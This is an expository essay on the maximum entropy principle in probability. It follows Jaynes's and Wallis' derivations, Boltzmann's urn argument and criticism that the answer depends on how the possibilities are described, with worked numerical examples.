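# Wallis' derivation of maximum entropy and the dispute over whether maximum entropy is a rational rule of inference

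## What does the maximum entropy rule tell you to do?

The principle of maximum entropy, or MaxEnt, is a rule for choosing probabilities from partial information. It applies when someone knows a few facts about a probability distribution, such as its average, but many distributions fit those facts. The rule is to adopt the one with the greatest Shannon entropy, a quantity that is largest when all outcomes are equally probable.

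The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed the rule in 1957. Holmes writes in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that Jaynes, as a graduate student, had come across the work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in the Princeton library. Shannon's formula for uncertainty had the same form as one that physicists already used for heat and gases, and Josiah Gibbs had long before maximised that physical formula under a fixed average energy. Jaynes's new claim was that this procedure is a general method of reasoning, which works as well for dice as for molecules. Philosophers and statisticians have disputed that claim for decades.

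### The gap that indifference leaves

Jaynes took probabilities to be degrees of belief. On this view, a probability of 1/6 for a six describes how strongly someone expects a six, given what they know, and it makes sense even if nobody ever throws the die again. Some who hold this view let each person choose a starting point, but Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, required that people with the same information assign the same probabilities, and looked for a definite procedure for assigning them. The statistician L. J. Savage, whose theory Jaynes was attacking, held that two reasonable people can share all their evidence and still differ. Anyone who agrees with Savage will doubt from the start that there is one right answer for MaxEnt to find.

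The principle of indifference already covered the simplest cases. It assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favors none of them. If a quantity can be 1, 2 or 3, and someone knows nothing else about it, each value gets 1/3. But as Jaynes noted in *Discrete prior probabilities* (2003), a chapter of a posthumous textbook, people often have information that rules out none of the possibilities but gives a reason to prefer one. The principle then no longer applies, and it offers no other way to assign probabilities.

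Suppose a quantity is 1, 2 or 3, and someone knows only that its mean is 2.3. The mean here is the expected value, the sum of the values weighted by their probabilities. The probabilities p_1, p_2 and p_3 must then satisfy p_1 + p_2 + p_3 = 1 and p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 = 2.3. Subtracting twice the first equation from the second gives p_3 − p_1 = 0.3, so 3 is more probable than 1. But p_2 can still be anything from 0 to 0.7, because the laws of probability give no third equation to determine it. The possible distributions range from (0.35, 0, 0.65), which rules out the middle value, to (0, 0.7, 0.3), which makes it the most probable.

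### Entropy, constraints and the rule

MaxEnt supplies the missing condition by ranking the candidates. The Shannon entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i

with natural logarithms, and with outcomes of probability zero adding nothing. If one outcome is certain, H is 0. If n outcomes are equally probable, H is log n, its largest possible value. A fair coin has entropy 0.693, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325.

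People often say that entropy measures uncertainty, or missing information, but these words can mislead. The mathematician Richard Hamming pointed out that a book of random letters has the most information by this measure, and argued that the technical sense of "information" captures only part of the ordinary one. Hunter (2013), in *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference*, replied that the two senses agree once we say what the information is about. A random book contains a great deal of information about which letters are in it and none about the world outside. This seems right for that example, but it doesn't settle whether entropy correctly measures how little somebody has assumed.

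A second quantity compares two distributions. The relative entropy of p with respect to a starting distribution q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i)

The relative entropy D(p‖q) is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise, so it indicates how far p departs from q. (It isn't strictly a distance, since swapping p and q usually changes the value.) If q gives each of n outcomes the probability 1/n, then D(p‖q) = log n − H(p), so minimising relative entropy to this q is the same as maximising entropy.

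A constraint is a condition that the distribution must satisfy, usually that some quantity has a given expected value. Not everything a person knows can be used as a constraint. In 1968 Jaynes called information "testable" if a procedure can determine, for any proposed distribution, whether it agrees with the information. "There is at least a 90 percent probability that the parameter exceeds 10" is testable. Jaynes's example of untestable information is that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the parameter might exceed 100. If Jones is a good judge, this is evidence, but no one can say which distributions it excludes.

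The maximum entropy rule tells you to write your testable information as constraints and, among the distributions that satisfy them, adopt the one with the greatest H. Jaynes described this as the distribution that "assumes the least" beyond what you know. If the only constraint is that the probabilities add up to 1, the result is the even distribution, so MaxEnt includes the principle of indifference as a special case.

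### Working out the answer

Suppose the possible values are x_1, …, x_n and the mean is m. The standard tool for finding a maximum under side conditions is the method of Lagrange multipliers. We add each condition to H, multiplied by an unknown constant, and look for the point where the derivatives vanish. The function to work with is

−Σ p_i log p_i + α(Σ p_i − 1) + λ(Σ p_i x_i − m)

Setting its derivative with respect to p_i to zero gives −log p_i − 1 + α + λx_i = 0. Solving for p_i, and choosing α so that the probabilities add up to 1, we get

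p_i = e^{λx_i} / Z, where Z = Σ e^{λx_i}

The remaining constant λ must make the mean equal m. It is positive when m is above the unweighted average of the values, negative when m is below it, and zero when the two are equal. With several constraints, the form is the same except that the exponent has one such term for each.

That the derivatives vanish doesn't yet prove that this is the maximum. Relative entropy gives a quick proof. Let p be the exponential solution and r any other distribution with the same mean. Since log p_i = λx_i − log Z, the sum −Σ r_i log p_i equals log Z − λm. The sum −Σ p_i log p_i has the same value, because it depends on the distribution only through the mean, and that sum is H(p). It follows that

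H(r) = H(p) − D(r‖p)

If a distribution r has the same mean as p, its entropy is lower than p's by exactly the relative entropy D(r‖p). Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when r is p, so no other distribution with that mean has as much entropy as p.

In the three-value problem the values are evenly spaced, so the exponential form makes each probability a fixed multiple of the one before. That means p_2² = p_1p_3, which is the third equation the problem lacked. The other two equations give p_1 = (1 − p_2 − (m − 2))/2 and p_3 = (1 − p_2 + (m − 2))/2. Substituting these leads to the quadratic 3p_2² + 2p_2 − 1 + (m − 2)² = 0, whose positive root is

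p_2 = (1/3)[√(4 − 3(m − 2)²) − 1]

At m = 2 this is 1/3, which agrees with the principle of indifference. At m = 3 it is 0, since the quantity must then be 3. At m = 2.3 the distribution is about (0.195, 0.310, 0.495), with λ ≈ 0.466, so each value is about 1.59 times as probable as the one below it. Here is that distribution alongside some others with the same mean.

| p_1 | p_2 | p_3 | Entropy |
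|---|---|---|---|
| 0.350 | 0 | 0.650 | 0.647 |
| 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.550 | 0.997 |
| 0.195 | 0.310 | 0.495 | 1.030 |
| 0.150 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 1.010 |
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.611 |

The two extreme distributions have low entropy because each excludes a value that the evidence leaves open. Near the maximum, though, entropy hardly changes. The rounded distribution (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) also has mean 2.3, and its entropy is only about 0.0003 below the maximum. The third decimal place of the MaxEnt answer comes from the maximisation and doesn't reflect precise knowledge.

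The best-known example is a die. In lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, as van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, relates, Jaynes imagined a die that someone has tossed a very large number of times, with an average of 4.5 spots instead of the 3.5 that we'd expect from an honest one. What are the probabilities for the next toss? Taking 4.5 as the expected value, MaxEnt gives, for one to six spots:

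(0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240, 0.347)

Each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the next lower face. A six is a little more than twice as probable as on a fair die, and a one is about a third as probable.

Jaynes's data are about past tosses, but the constraint is about somebody's probabilities for the next one. To get from one to the other, Jaynes set the expected value equal to the observed average. This is an extra assumption, called the constraint rule, and several critics think it is where the method goes wrong. The three-value problem doesn't need this assumption because it stipulates the expected value.

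### Assigning, revising and predicting

People use the same calculation in at least three different ways, and an argument that supports one may not support the others.

Jaynes mainly wanted a way to assign initial probabilities, before any further evidence comes in. The example in the 1968 paper is an impurity atom that can occupy any of a row of sites in a crystal. X-ray experiments have shown that the atoms somewhat prefer certain sites, and that a particular cosine function of position averaged 0.3 in many earlier instances. Jaynes maximised entropy under that constraint to get probabilities for the sites. If someone later fires neutrons at the crystal and counts how many bounce off, these probabilities are the starting point, and they are updated with Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, rather than with MaxEnt.

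Jaynes did not expect such probabilities to predict much when they rest on little information. Before any neutron data, the chance that a single neutron bounces off is 0.48 under the crystal distribution, against 0.50 if all sites were equally probable. But the chance at any one site could easily lie anywhere between 0.13 and 0.83. In Jaynes's view, MaxEnt predicts a quantity reliably only when the resulting distribution is sharply peaked at some value of that quantity. This happens in the physics of gases, where the number of possible states is enormous and the relative width of the peak is typically around 10⁻¹².

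People also use the rule to revise probabilities they already have. They start from a distribution q, learn a constraint, and move to the distribution that satisfies it with the least relative entropy from q. The solution is again exponential, with q as a weight: p_i is proportional to q_i e^{λx_i}. In the three-value problem, someone who begins with (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and learns that the mean is 2.3 ends at about (0.23, 0.24, 0.53), whereas someone who begins with equal probabilities and learns the same mean ends at (0.195, 0.310, 0.495).

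Hunter held that this is what MaxEnt always does. He divided the theory of rational belief into one part about which beliefs are consistent at a given time and another about how beliefs should change. If I think a die is fair, the probability axioms determine the probability of "one or two". If I then learn that the expected number of spots is 4.5, the axioms don't determine my new beliefs, since many consistent sets of beliefs fit that information. Hunter put MaxEnt in the part about change, and treated the plain rule as a revision that starts from equal probabilities. On this view, the rule can't explain where first probabilities come from, because the equal probabilities are an assumption. *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, a 1995 paper by the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink, likewise describes MaxEnt, which others later generalised to relative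 entropy, as an extension of the principle of insufficient reason, another name for indifference.

MaxEnt is also used to predict frequencies. Someone might take 0.347 as a forecast that about 35 percent of future tosses will be sixes. Jaynes took different positions on this use. In his 1968 paper, he argued that MaxEnt probabilities correspond to observable frequencies in a precise sense when they describe a repeated experiment. He added that the rule is most useful where the observed frequencies disagree with it, since a mismatch points to some constraint that nobody had noticed. Ten years later, as van Enk reports, Jaynes wrote of the die that the solution "does not, and cannot, make any statement about frequencies" and concerns a single toss. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who bluntly criticizes the rule as a general method of inference in his notes *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*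 (2006), thinks it is useful only for predicting frequencies. Under special circumstances, which include a very large sample from an even distribution, it is a shortcut to the result of an exact probability calculation.

### Why this function?

None of this explains why we should maximise H and not something else. Jaynes first justified the choice with a result from Shannon's 1948 paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon required a measure of uncertainty to change continuously with the probabilities and, for equally probable outcomes, to grow with their number. The third condition, additivity, says that if we split a choice into stages, the uncertainty of the whole should equal that of the first stage plus that of each later stage, weighted by the probability of reaching it. For instance, one can choose among outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 by tossing a fair coin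 and then, half the time, making a further choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) must equal H(1/2, 1/2) + ½H(2/3, 1/3). Shannon proved that only −Σ p_i log p_i, up to a constant factor, meets all three conditions. Jaynes concluded that a person who adopts any distribution with less entropy than the constraints allow is claiming to know something they don't. The argument needs additivity to single out H, because the function 1 − Σ p_i² meets the other two conditions and maximising it generally leads to different probabilities. Yet Jaynes found additivity the hardest condition to defend. In the textbook chapter, Jaynes conceded that it was less intuitively compelling than the assumptions behind the ordinary rules of probability, but suspected that the wording was at fault and was reassured that other routes led to the same function.

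In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson derived the maximum entropy rule from axioms about the consistency of inferences rather than about uncertainty. Wallis' derivation is older and simpler. Instead of a measure of uncertainty, it uses an imaginary game in which someone scatters small equal units of probability at random over the possibilities and keeps only the results that fit the information.

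## How does Wallis' argument reach maximum entropy by counting?

Graham Wallis suggested the idea to Jaynes in 1962. Jaynes published the argument in section 11.4 of *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (Cambridge University Press, 2003), noting that his version differs slightly from Wallis' own.

### The game

Someone has a total probability of 1 to spread over m possibilities, and some information to guide them. Jaynes divides the total into n equal units, each worth 1/n, with n much larger than m. A blindfolded friend tosses the units at m boxes of the same size, one for each possibility. Every unit is equally likely to land in any box, and no toss affects another. If box i ends up with n_i units, the friend has produced the probabilities p_i = n_i/n.

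You then compare this distribution with your information. If the two conflict, you discard the distribution and the friend starts again with all n units. Otherwise, you accept it and the game ends. Jaynes asked which distribution the game is most likely to produce.

Each unit can land in any of m boxes, so there are mⁿ possible sequences of tosses, all equally probable. Many sequences lead to the same counts. The number that do is the multiplicity

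W = n!/(n_1! n_2! … n_m!)

With four units and two boxes, for example, six sequences put two units in each box and only one puts all four in the first. The probability of a set of counts is W/mⁿ. Discarding the results that conflict with the information doesn't change the relative odds of the rest, so a result that was twice as probable as another before the check still is afterwards. The most probable accepted result is therefore the one with the greatest W.

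*Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) describes the check as a Bayesian step in which we give every sequence of n draws the same prior probability and then condition on the constraints.

### Ten units

In the three-value problem the mean is 2.3, so with ten units the values must add up to 23. The third box must therefore hold three more units than the first, and only four sets of counts fit.

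| Units on 1, 2 and 3 | Multiplicity W | Share of accepted plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 7, 3 | 120 | 2.5% |
| 1, 5, 4 | 1,260 | 26.6% |
| 2, 3, 5 | 2,520 | 53.2% |
| 3, 1, 6 | 840 | 17.7% |

Of the 59,049 possible sequences, 4,740 satisfy the constraint, so the friend succeeds about 8 percent of the time. The most probable result is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). MaxEnt gives (0.195, 0.310, 0.495), which is much closer to that result than to any of the other three.

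Jaynes foresaw a complaint about stopping at the first acceptable result, since other acceptable results might have turned up instead. The remedy was to average over all of them, weighting each by its multiplicity. With ten units, this gives (0.186, 0.328, 0.486), which differs from the most probable result, and the rules of the game don't determine which of the two to prefer. The engineer Niven (2009), in *Combinatorial Entropies and Statistics*, treated both as reasonable summaries of a system with many possible outcomes. The most probable result is usually easier to find, because ordinary maximisation methods apply, while the average requires a sum over a number of results that can grow very fast. Niven thought the average important for small systems and lopsided distributions.

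### Smaller units

Ten units can only express tenths, so Jaynes let n grow. To see what happens to W we need Stirling's approximation for large factorials, log n! ≈ n log n − n. Applied to every factorial in W, it gives

log W ≈ n log n − n − Σ (n_i log n_i − n_i)

The n_i add up to n, so the terms without logarithms cancel. Writing n_i as np_i turns Σ n_i log n_i into n log n + n Σ p_i log p_i, and the n log n terms cancel too. What remains is −n Σ p_i log p_i, so

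(1/n) log W → −Σ p_i log p_i = H(p)

Entropy appears in the game without being assumed, because the logarithm of the multiplicity W, divided by the number of units n, approaches the entropy H as n grows. Since log W increases with W, maximizing W becomes, in the limit, maximizing H. The convergence is rather slow. For the proportions (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), whose entropy is 1.030, (1/n) log W is 0.783 with ten units, 0.983 with a hundred and 1.023 with a thousand.

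Jaynes left a gap in this argument. Grendár and Grendár, in *What is the question that MaxEnt answers?*, restated the limit as a theorem and pointed out that it assumes the count in every box grows without bound. A constraint on the mean always admits some results that violate this assumption, such as the one above with nothing in the first box. They concluded that Wallis' argument gives an interesting limit for W but doesn't yet justify maximising entropy under constraints.

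The complaint is fair, but two bounds on W close the gap. Suppose the units fell into the boxes with probabilities p_i = n_i/n. Each sequence with these counts would then have probability e^{−nH}. The probabilities of all W sequences can't add up to more than 1, so W is at most e^{nH}. Under the same supposition, these counts are the most probable, and there are at most (n+1)^m possible sets of counts, so W is at least e^{nH}/(n+1)^m. Both bounds hold when some boxes are empty. Whatever the counts, (1/n) log W therefore differs from H by at most m log(n+1)/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Once n is large enough, a result whose entropy falls short of the maximum by any fixed amount can arise in fewer ways than the maximum-entropy result. Grendár and Grendár reached the same conclusion by comparing the equations that the two maxima satisfy.

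### Why the winner and the average merge

As n grows, the number of results that fit grows slowly, while the ratios between their multiplicities grow exponentially. In the three-value problem, 36 sets of counts fit at n = 100 and 351 at n = 1,000. The distribution (0.25, 0.20, 0.55) has the right mean and an entropy only 0.033 below the maximum, yet at n = 1,000 the maximum-entropy distribution can arise in more than 10¹⁴ times as many ways. A few hundred other results are too few to offset ratios that large, so nearly all accepted plays end close to the maximum-entropy distribution, and their average must be close to it as well.

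| Units | Most probable accepted result | Average of accepted results |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.200, 0.300, 0.500) | (0.1861, 0.3278, 0.4861) |
| 100 | (0.190, 0.320, 0.490) | (0.1939, 0.3121, 0.4939) |
| 1,000 | (0.195, 0.310, 0.495) | (0.1947, 0.3106, 0.4947) |
| Limit (MaxEnt) | (0.1948, 0.3104, 0.4948) | (0.1948, 0.3104, 0.4948) |

At a hundred units, the average has a smaller error than the winner because it doesn't have to be a whole number of hundredths. Its error falls about tenfold with each row. Grendár and Grendár saw the same pattern in an example with four values and a mean of 3.2, and noted that the average converges faster. They had only numerical evidence that it converges, but convergence follows from the crowding of accepted plays around the maximum.

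The single most probable result is not very important in itself, because its share of accepted plays falls from 53 percent with ten units to 17 percent with a hundred and 6 percent with a thousand. Meanwhile, the share of plays that land near it grows. The proportion that put p_1 within 0.05 of the MaxEnt value rises from 53 percent with ten units to 98 percent with a hundred and practically 100 percent with a thousand.

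By then the game would be impossible to play in practice. With a thousand units, fewer than one attempt in 10³¹ would give a mean of exactly 2.3. This doesn't weaken the argument, since the game only defines which distribution to calculate.

### When no result fits

Ten, a hundred and a thousand units were convenient choices because a mean of 2.3 is possible only when the number of units is a multiple of ten. With seven units, for example, the values would have to add up to 16.1, which is impossible for whole numbers, so the friend would keep tossing forever. If the known mean were the square root of 5, about 2.236, no finite number of units could produce it.

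We can fix this by accepting any result whose mean is close enough to 2.3. With a tolerance of 0.05, any mean from 2.25 to 2.35 will do, and some result always fits when there are ten or more units. But the tolerance also shifts the answer a little. Distributions with means closer to 2 can have more entropy, so as n grows, the means of the accepted plays concentrate near 2.25. The limit is the MaxEnt distribution for a mean of 2.25, about (0.216, 0.318, 0.466). With a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is about (0.199, 0.312, 0.489). As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the limit approaches the MaxEnt distribution for 2.3.

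For each tolerance, we first let the number of units n grow, and only then make the tolerance smaller. If we took the tolerance to zero with n fixed, we'd often be left with no results again.

### Boxes of unequal size

The mathematics does not require the boxes to be equal in size. Gatterbauer's (2025) lecture slides, *Maximum Entropy Principle*, use a lucky wheel whose sectors for 1, 2 and 3 take up 25, 25 and 50 percent of it. Spinning this wheel n times and keeping only the runs with the right total is the same as playing the game with boxes of different sizes.

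Let a unit land in box i with probability q_i. The probability of a set of counts is now

P = n!/(n_1! … n_m!) · q_1^{n_1} … q_m^{n_m}

and the logarithm gains an extra term, Σ n_i log q_i. Dividing by n and taking the limit as before gives

(1/n) log P → −Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i) = −D(p‖q)

The most probable accepted result is now the one with the least relative entropy from q, so counting also supports the more general rule, with the box sizes as the starting distribution.

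If the boxes in the three-value problem have sizes (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), each unit in the first box doubles a result's weight, so the four results from before now have relative weights of 120, 2,520, 10,080 and 6,720. With ten units, the most likely result is still (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), because the possible results are so far apart, but the average shifts to about (0.220, 0.259, 0.520). With a hundred units, the most likely result also shifts, to (0.23, 0.24, 0.53), which agrees to two decimals with the distribution of least relative entropy.

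The rules of the game don't fix the sizes of the boxes. Someone who makes them equal has already chosen the uniform distribution as a starting point, and Hunter held that this is true of MaxEnt generally. The argument can't replace the principle of indifference because it uses that principle from the first toss.

### What Jaynes claimed for the argument

Jaynes found the derivation attractive partly because it doesn't use Shannon's conditions on a measure of uncertainty, not even additivity. A person who thinks "amount of uncertainty" is too vague to measure can still follow every step. The independence of the tosses plays the role that additivity played in Shannon's proof, and it makes the count a ratio of factorials.

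The derivation also doesn't require the possibilities to be outcomes of a repeatable experiment. They could be three explanations of a single event. Only the imaginary tossing is repeated, and the argument assumes no link between the resulting probabilities and the frequencies of anything.

Jaynes also points out that even if Shannon was right that entropy measures uncertainty, it takes a further step to conclude that we should choose the distribution with the most entropy. Someone might prefer a middling value among the distributions that fit the constraints. Wallis' game doesn't need this step, because the distribution with the greatest entropy is the one the tosses most often come close to.

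Jaynes concluded only that anyone who accepts the game as a fair way to allocate probabilities must accept MaxEnt. The factor of 10¹⁴ in MaxEnt's favour came from using a thousand units, and with ten thousand it would be above 10¹⁴⁰. But we choose the number of units, and a finer division adds no evidence about the quantity. These odds measure how strongly the game favours MaxEnt, so they give someone who doubts the game no reason to be more confident in the answer.

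Grendár and Grendár criticize MaxEnt for giving the same answer whatever the sample size. They and Niven recommend finding the most probable counts directly when n is finite, and regard MaxEnt as the limiting case. That is sensible if n is the number of actual draws or particles. But n is arbitrary in Wallis' argument, and his units aren't a sample of anything, so taking the limit doesn't discard a real sample size.

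### Boltzmann's urn

The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had used almost the same procedure in an 1877 paper that related the entropy of a gas to probability, which Sharp and Matschinsky (2015) put into English in *Translation of Ludwig Boltzmann’s Paper*. Boltzmann imagined seven molecules sharing 7 units of energy, each with a whole number of units. There are 1,716 ways to assign energies to the individual molecules, which Boltzmann called complexions. They fall into 15 classes according to how many molecules have each energy. The largest class has 420 complexions, in which three molecules have no energy, two have one unit, one has two and one has three.

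To interpret these numbers as probabilities, Boltzmann imagined an urn with equal numbers of slips marked 0 to 7. He pictured drawing seven slips, writing down their numbers, putting them back, and repeating this many times, then discarding every set of seven that doesn't add up to 7. This is Wallis' game with molecules in place of units of probability and energies in place of boxes. Boltzmann maximised the count with Stirling's approximation and found that each energy level holds a constant fraction of the molecules in the level below, which is the exponential form that MaxEnt gives. The formula is fairly accurate even for seven molecules, predicting 3.45, 1.76, 0.89 and 0.46 molecules in the first four levels, where the distribution with the highest count has 3, 2, 1 and 1. Boltzmann also found that the average over all complexions gives the same distribution in the limit.

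Boltzmann suggested in the paper that, instead of discarding whole sets of seven, we could remove from the urn after each draw the slips that would make a total of 7 impossible. This would change the odds, because every number is still possible on the first draw and a 7 would come up one time in eight, whereas only one of the 1,716 complexions gives the first molecule all the energy. The friend in Wallis' game must likewise toss all the units before anyone checks the result, because steering the later tosses towards the right mean would lead to a different distribution.

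Boltzmann also had the version with unequal boxes. *From Physics to Statistics* (2026) traces the plain entropy formula to his 1877 count and the formula with a starting distribution to his 1878 paper.

Wallis' and Boltzmann's arguments use the same mathematics but are about different things. Boltzmann's counts are the numbers of gas molecules at each energy. His constraint is a physical fact, that the gas's total energy stays fixed, and he concludes that a gas left alone will settle into the class with the most complexions. The discrete energies were a simplification, and *Maximum Entropy* (2009) quotes Boltzmann calling them "an unrealizable fiction", but the molecules were meant to be real. In Wallis' game the counts give the probabilities that someone is trying to choose, and no physical process settles into the selected arrangement.

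Even within physics, it wasn't obvious what the probabilities of complexions meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004), Boltzmann used the word "probability" in four technical senses over the years. In earlier work it could mean the fraction of molecules in a given state, or the fraction of time that a molecule spends there. In his 1877 paper, the distribution of molecules over states was itself random and had its own probability. That change makes the paper very similar to Wallis' game, where chance also produces the distribution.

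Physicists can test a way of counting, though. In the 1920s, as Niven recounts, they had to abandon Boltzmann's count for particles that are indistinguishable even in principle. Exchanging two such particles doesn't produce a new arrangement, so the multiplicities are different, and maximising them gives distributions that differ from Boltzmann's and correctly describe light and electrons. No measurement could similarly show that the units in Wallis' game should count as distinct, or that the boxes should be equal.

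## Is Wallis' game a fair way to share out probability?

Jaynes claimed only that anyone who accepts the game as fair must accept MaxEnt, so the derivation is only as convincing as the game's rules. Someone could change the equal boxes, the independent tosses, the discarding of results that don't satisfy the constraints, or the choice of the most probable result, and still call the game fair. We can use the three-value problem to calculate how much each change would affect the resulting distribution.

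### Which boxes?

Before the friend can toss anything, someone has to list the possibilities and make a box for each. With the list 1, 2, 3, the game leads to (0.195, 0.310, 0.495). But suppose the quantity can take the value 2 in two different ways, and each way gets its own box. The boxes are still equal, but a unit now has two chances of landing on 2. If x stands for e^λ, the three values have weights 1, 2x and x², which add up to (1 + x)². So p_3 − p_1 is (x² − 1)/(1 + x)², or (x − 1)/(x + 1). Setting this equal to 0.3 gives x = 13/7, and the answer becomes

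(0.1225, 0.455, 0.4225)

The mean is still 2.3, but 2 is now more probable than 3.

The longer list can be the right one. The quantity might be 1 plus the number of heads in two tosses of a bent coin. Then 2 arises in two ways, heads first or tails first, and the new answer is exactly right for a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. Someone who knows that the quantity is produced this way should use four boxes, but someone who knows only the three values and the mean can't tell whether to use three or four.

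Changing the number of boxes for each value can make MaxEnt give any distribution with mean 2.3 whose probabilities are positive rational numbers. Suppose there are five boxes for the value 1, four for 2 and eleven for 3. An even spread over these twenty boxes already has mean 2.3, so MaxEnt leaves it unchanged and the answer is (0.25, 0.20, 0.55). The same construction works for the other distributions.

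Some changes to the list make no difference, though. With one box for 1, two for 2 and four for 3, the answer is the same as with one box each, because the doubling is itself an exponential and λ adjusts to cancel it. If the three values have b_1, b_2 and b_3 boxes, the answer always satisfies

p_2² = (b_2² / b_1b_3) · p_1p_3

With one box each, this is p_2² = p_1p_3, the third equation that the problem lacked. It comes entirely from the list of boxes, and the information supplies the other two.

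The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld proved in *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986) that this sensitivity is general. The MaxEnt distribution can change with the set of possibilities we define it over, even when every set can express all the constraints and the solution satisfies them. Seidenfeld concluded that MaxEnt has the same long-known problems as the principle of indifference. We'd expect this from the game, since its first rule is the principle of indifference.

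### Sides and volumes

Jaynes took the problem seriously for continuous quantities but not for discrete ones. In his 1968 paper, he reported that years of use in physics and engineering had turned up no discrete case in which MaxEnt gave an unreasonable result, and suggested that it might be the final answer for such cases. The split box shows that discrete cases can raise the problem too, though continuous quantities raise it most sharply because they come with no list of possibilities.

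Suppose we know only that the side x of a cube is between 1 and 3 centimetres. If we divide that range into many boxes of equal width, half the units will land below 2 centimetres. But we could just as well divide the range of volumes into boxes of equal width. The volume x³ runs from 1 to 27 cubic centimetres, and a side below 2 means a volume below 8, so only 7/26 of the units, or 27 percent, will land there.

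Knowing the mean can remove most of the disagreement. If we learn that the expected side is 2.3 centimetres, the two sets of boxes give probabilities of 27.8 and 27.5 percent that the side is below 2 centimetres. Boxes of equal volume give each side x a weight of x², which rises roughly like an exponential over so short a range, so λ cancels most of the weight's effect. Over a range from 1 to 1,000, no exponential comes close to x², and the two answers differ substantially again.

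Jaynes's reply starts from a discrete list and adds more and more points to it. In the limit the points have a density m(x), which plays the part of the box sizes, and the quantity to maximise is

H_c = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx

If we change from x to x³, p and m change in the same way, so their ratio stays the same. People who agree on m will therefore agree on the answer, whether they work with sides or with volumes. (The simpler formula −∫ p log p lacks this property, and Jaynes pointed out that nobody had derived it.) With no constraints, the solution is m itself, so m must describe complete ignorance of x. To decide how to make the boxes, we therefore have to decide which distribution describes complete ignorance.

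### Indifference between problems

To find m, Jaynes used transformation groups, which are sets of changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one. Suppose a source emits particles at an unknown constant rate r, and two observers time it with watches that run at different speeds, so that a rate of r for one is a rate of cr for the other. The first assigns r a density f, and the second assigns the converted rate a density g. Because they are describing the same source, f(r) must equal c·g(cr). Jaynes's basic requirement was that people with the same information assign the same probabilities, and the observers are equally ignorant, so f and g must be the same function. Then f(r) = c·f(cr) for every c, and setting r = 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c. The density must therefore be proportional to 1/r, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the rate.

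This method solves at least some of the standard puzzles. One commenter in the online discussion *The Principle of Maximum Entropy* asks how to express ignorance of a constant A that multiplies the speed of a chemical reaction. The formula can also be written with a = log A, and spreading probability evenly over a is not the same as spreading it evenly over A. By Jaynes's reasoning, changing the unit of speed multiplies A by a constant, so if the choice of unit tells us nothing, the probability should be spread evenly over a.

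Jaynes described this as indifference between problems rather than between events. Whether two events are equally probable is a matter of intuition, which can go wrong even when there is an obvious symmetry, as in Joseph Bertrand's nineteenth-century paradox. If a straight line is drawn at random across a circle, how likely is the part inside to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits in the circle? The answer is 1/3 if we spread the endpoints evenly round the circle, 1/2 if we spread the line's distance from the centre evenly, and 1/4 if we spread the midpoint evenly over the disc. Jaynes observed that the problem doesn't specify exactly where the circle is, so its solution can't depend on that. Only the second method gives the same distribution when the circle moves slightly, so the answer is 1/2.

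The method works only if the problem suggests a definite set of transformations, as Jaynes acknowledged, and people can disagree about which set that is. For an experiment with an unknown probability of success θ, Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace had spread probability evenly over the values of θ from 0 to 1. Jaynes instead imagined a large population whose members hold different values of θ because they have read conflicting reports. Everyone then receives the same new evidence, which multiplies each person's odds θ/(1 − θ) by the same factor. If the population is in total confusion, the spread of opinion should be the same afterwards as before. That requires an even spread over the logarithm of the odds, which gives θ a density proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)].

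The two answers lead to very different inferences. Suppose a chemist finds an unlabelled jar and a small sample of its contents dissolves in water. On the even spread, the probability that the next sample dissolves is only 2/3. On Jaynes's density, nearly all the weight moves to θ = 1, which is closer to what a chemist would conclude. But the total weight of Jaynes's density is infinite, even after this observation, so it isn't strictly a probability distribution. Jaynes decided that the even spread was right for someone who already knows that success and failure are both possible, and the other density for someone who doesn't know even that. This is a reasonable reading, but it means that "complete ignorance" has no single meaning until someone says which changes should not matter.

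Transformation groups help less with the three-value problem. Before we learn the mean, we might argue that relabelling the three values leaves the problem unchanged, so the boxes should be equal. But the same argument gives equal boxes to someone who lists four values. Relabelling doesn't change how many values are on the list, so this kind of symmetry can fix the sizes of the boxes but not their number.

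### Can any rule avoid the dependence?

Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller (2004), in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, asked whether a better rule could give the same answer however we describe the situation. They proved that any rule that does this and also ignores irrelevant information lets us conclude essentially nothing beyond what the premises already entail. To see why, suppose we know only that either A or B is true. A rule that treats the two alike must give A a probability of 1/2, if it gives any definite number. If we divide B into B_1 and B_2, a rule that treats all three alike must give A a probability of 1/3. Such a rule can give the same answer under both descriptions only by giving no definite number. In the three-value problem, it would let us conclude only that p_2 lies between 0 and 0.7, which the premises already entail.

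This result answers the complaint that MaxEnt is worse than its rivals, because any rule that picks a definite answer faces the same difficulty. But it doesn't help us decide between three boxes and four. Halpern and Koller proposed a compromise in which we first decide which changes of description should make no difference, then use relative entropy to build a rule that respects those changes. This is similar to Jaynes's transformations, and it also leaves a decision to the person who sets up the problem.

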